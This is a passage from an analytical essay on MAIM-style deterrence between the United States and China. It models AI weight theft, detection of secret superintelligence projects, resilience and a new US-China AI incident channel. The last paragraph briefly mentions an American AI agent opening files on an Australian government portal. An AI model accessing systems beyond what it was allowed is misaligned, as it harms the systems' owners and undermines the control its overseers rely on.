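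Theft could also make an attack less likely. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article says that stealing an AI's weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. In the model, a state that expects to obtain a copy has less to lose. If its loss, L, falls from 400 to 100, its threshold for attacking rises from 10 to 40 per cent. Delaney similarly suggests that China might not attack if it was confident that it could keep stealing what it needed.

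Relying on this has two difficulties. China has fewer advanced chips, so it might be unable to use a stolen model on the same scale as the Americans. And a company that discovers a theft will tighten its security, which also keeps out spies who were only observing. The rival would then lose both its chance to copy the next model and its view of the laboratory, just when it had new reason to worry.

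### Secret and acknowledged surveillance

Deterrence also depends on what the watched state believes. Suppose it is considering a secret ASI project worth V to it if the project succeeds, at a cost of K. It expects a chance q of a rival discovering and attacking the project, and a chance s that the attack works. Going ahead pays if

(1 − q × s) × V > K

With V at 100, K at 20 and s at 0.5, the project is worth pursuing even if the state is certain that its rival will detect it, because half of all attacks fail. The RAND critics raised a similar objection, arguing that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a determined state, because it would have to spend heavily on protection, which raises K, and might choose a less alarming way of developing AI.

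If attacks work nine times out of ten, the state should hold back when it expects at least an 89 per cent chance of being discovered.

In the first case, only one state can detect the other's superintelligence projects. If that state were China, as AI Frontiers suggests, it would be less likely to attack by mistake, and the United States would know that it probably could not keep a project secret. China would not be restrained in this way, and the United States would have to guess what China was building. Better American detection could therefore stabilize the relationship more than further improvements in China's.

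In the second case, both states can detect each other's projects reliably but keep this ability secret. Each may believe that it has only a 20 per cent chance of being found out when the real figure is 90 per cent. A state that believes this expects its project to be worth 82, more than the cost of 20, so it goes ahead. The rival finds the project and attacks. Either government could have avoided the conflict by disclosing how good its intelligence was.

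In the third case, each side knows that the other can detect its projects. The expected value of the same project is 19, just under its cost, so it never starts. Only in this case does good detection prevent both the project and the attack. This mutual knowledge is hard to establish, because a state that reveals what it can detect also reveals how to hide from it, as the United States may have done with India in 1995. A government could perhaps reveal results without revealing methods, for example by privately telling a rival the month in which one of its unannounced data centres started up. It would have to choose an example that several sources could have supplied.

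The third situation still offers no protection against a state that is too frightened to calculate this way or that expects to reach ASI before the attack arrives.

### Making an attack less tempting

Mueller groups the ways of preventing an attack on AI projects into three familiar kinds: making the attack less likely to work, threatening to punish it, and reassuring the potential attacker. The table starts with the very frightened state and changes one thing at a time.

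| Change | s | L | C | Belief needed before attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 400 | 20 | 10% |
| The target protects its data centres | 0.2 | 400 | 20 | 25% |
| The target credibly threatens retaliation | 0.5 | 400 | 60 | 30% |
| The frightened state becomes more resilient | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 40% |
| All three | 0.2 | 100 | 60 | Never attacks |

Resilience helps most on these figures, but only because they are based on the assumption that it would cut the loss by three-quarters. Jackson argues that a well-prepared country could lose the race and still recover, which is a reason to think the true loss might be smaller than governments fear. Frelinger and Mueller also propose resilience as an alternative to an all-out race. Another advantage is that a state can build resilience alone, without frightening anyone.

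Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", relies mainly on resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would collect as much intelligence as possible about the other's progress, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society and infrastructure for AI-related shocks. He argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could safely strike first, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes routine.

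His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country control. He admits that a clear threshold would change this. In a takeoff lasting a month, a promise not to attack would be very hard to keep, and hardened hospitals would do little to reassure a government that expected to lose everything. But a slow takeoff is a problem for MAIM, because there would be no obvious point at which to carry out the threat.

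Hendrycks and Mazarr both want good detection. Hendrycks's strategy needs it to make threats believable, while Mazarr expects intelligence on AI to become more important than intelligence on rival armies. They disagree about how states should act on what they detect, and about whether a state should make its own programme easier to see. Mazarr would hide and disperse parts of the American AI system to protect them from attack. If China did the same, each side would know less about the other, which would undermine the intelligence that his plan also calls for. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protective measures that a rival could interpret as preparation for a bid for dominance.

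Some forms of protection avoid this conflict. Openly declared spare transformers and backup sites would make sabotage less effective without hiding anything. A bunker would protect the chips better, but a rival would reasonably wonder why the state had put them there.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have taken a small step towards reassurance. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported on 25 September. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Washington now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so neither name commits the two sides to discussing ASI. They were due to hold their next exchange by November.

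A channel for incidents is much more limited than inspections or a promise not to attack, but it could prevent one kind of mistake. If an American AI agent opened files in a Chinese data centre, as one did on an Australian government portal in June, officials in Beijing might take it for the first step on MAIM's escalation ladder and respond in kind. A channel would let them ask Washington first, though they would still have to decide whether to believe the answer, and Washington might not have one until the developer reported what had happened.
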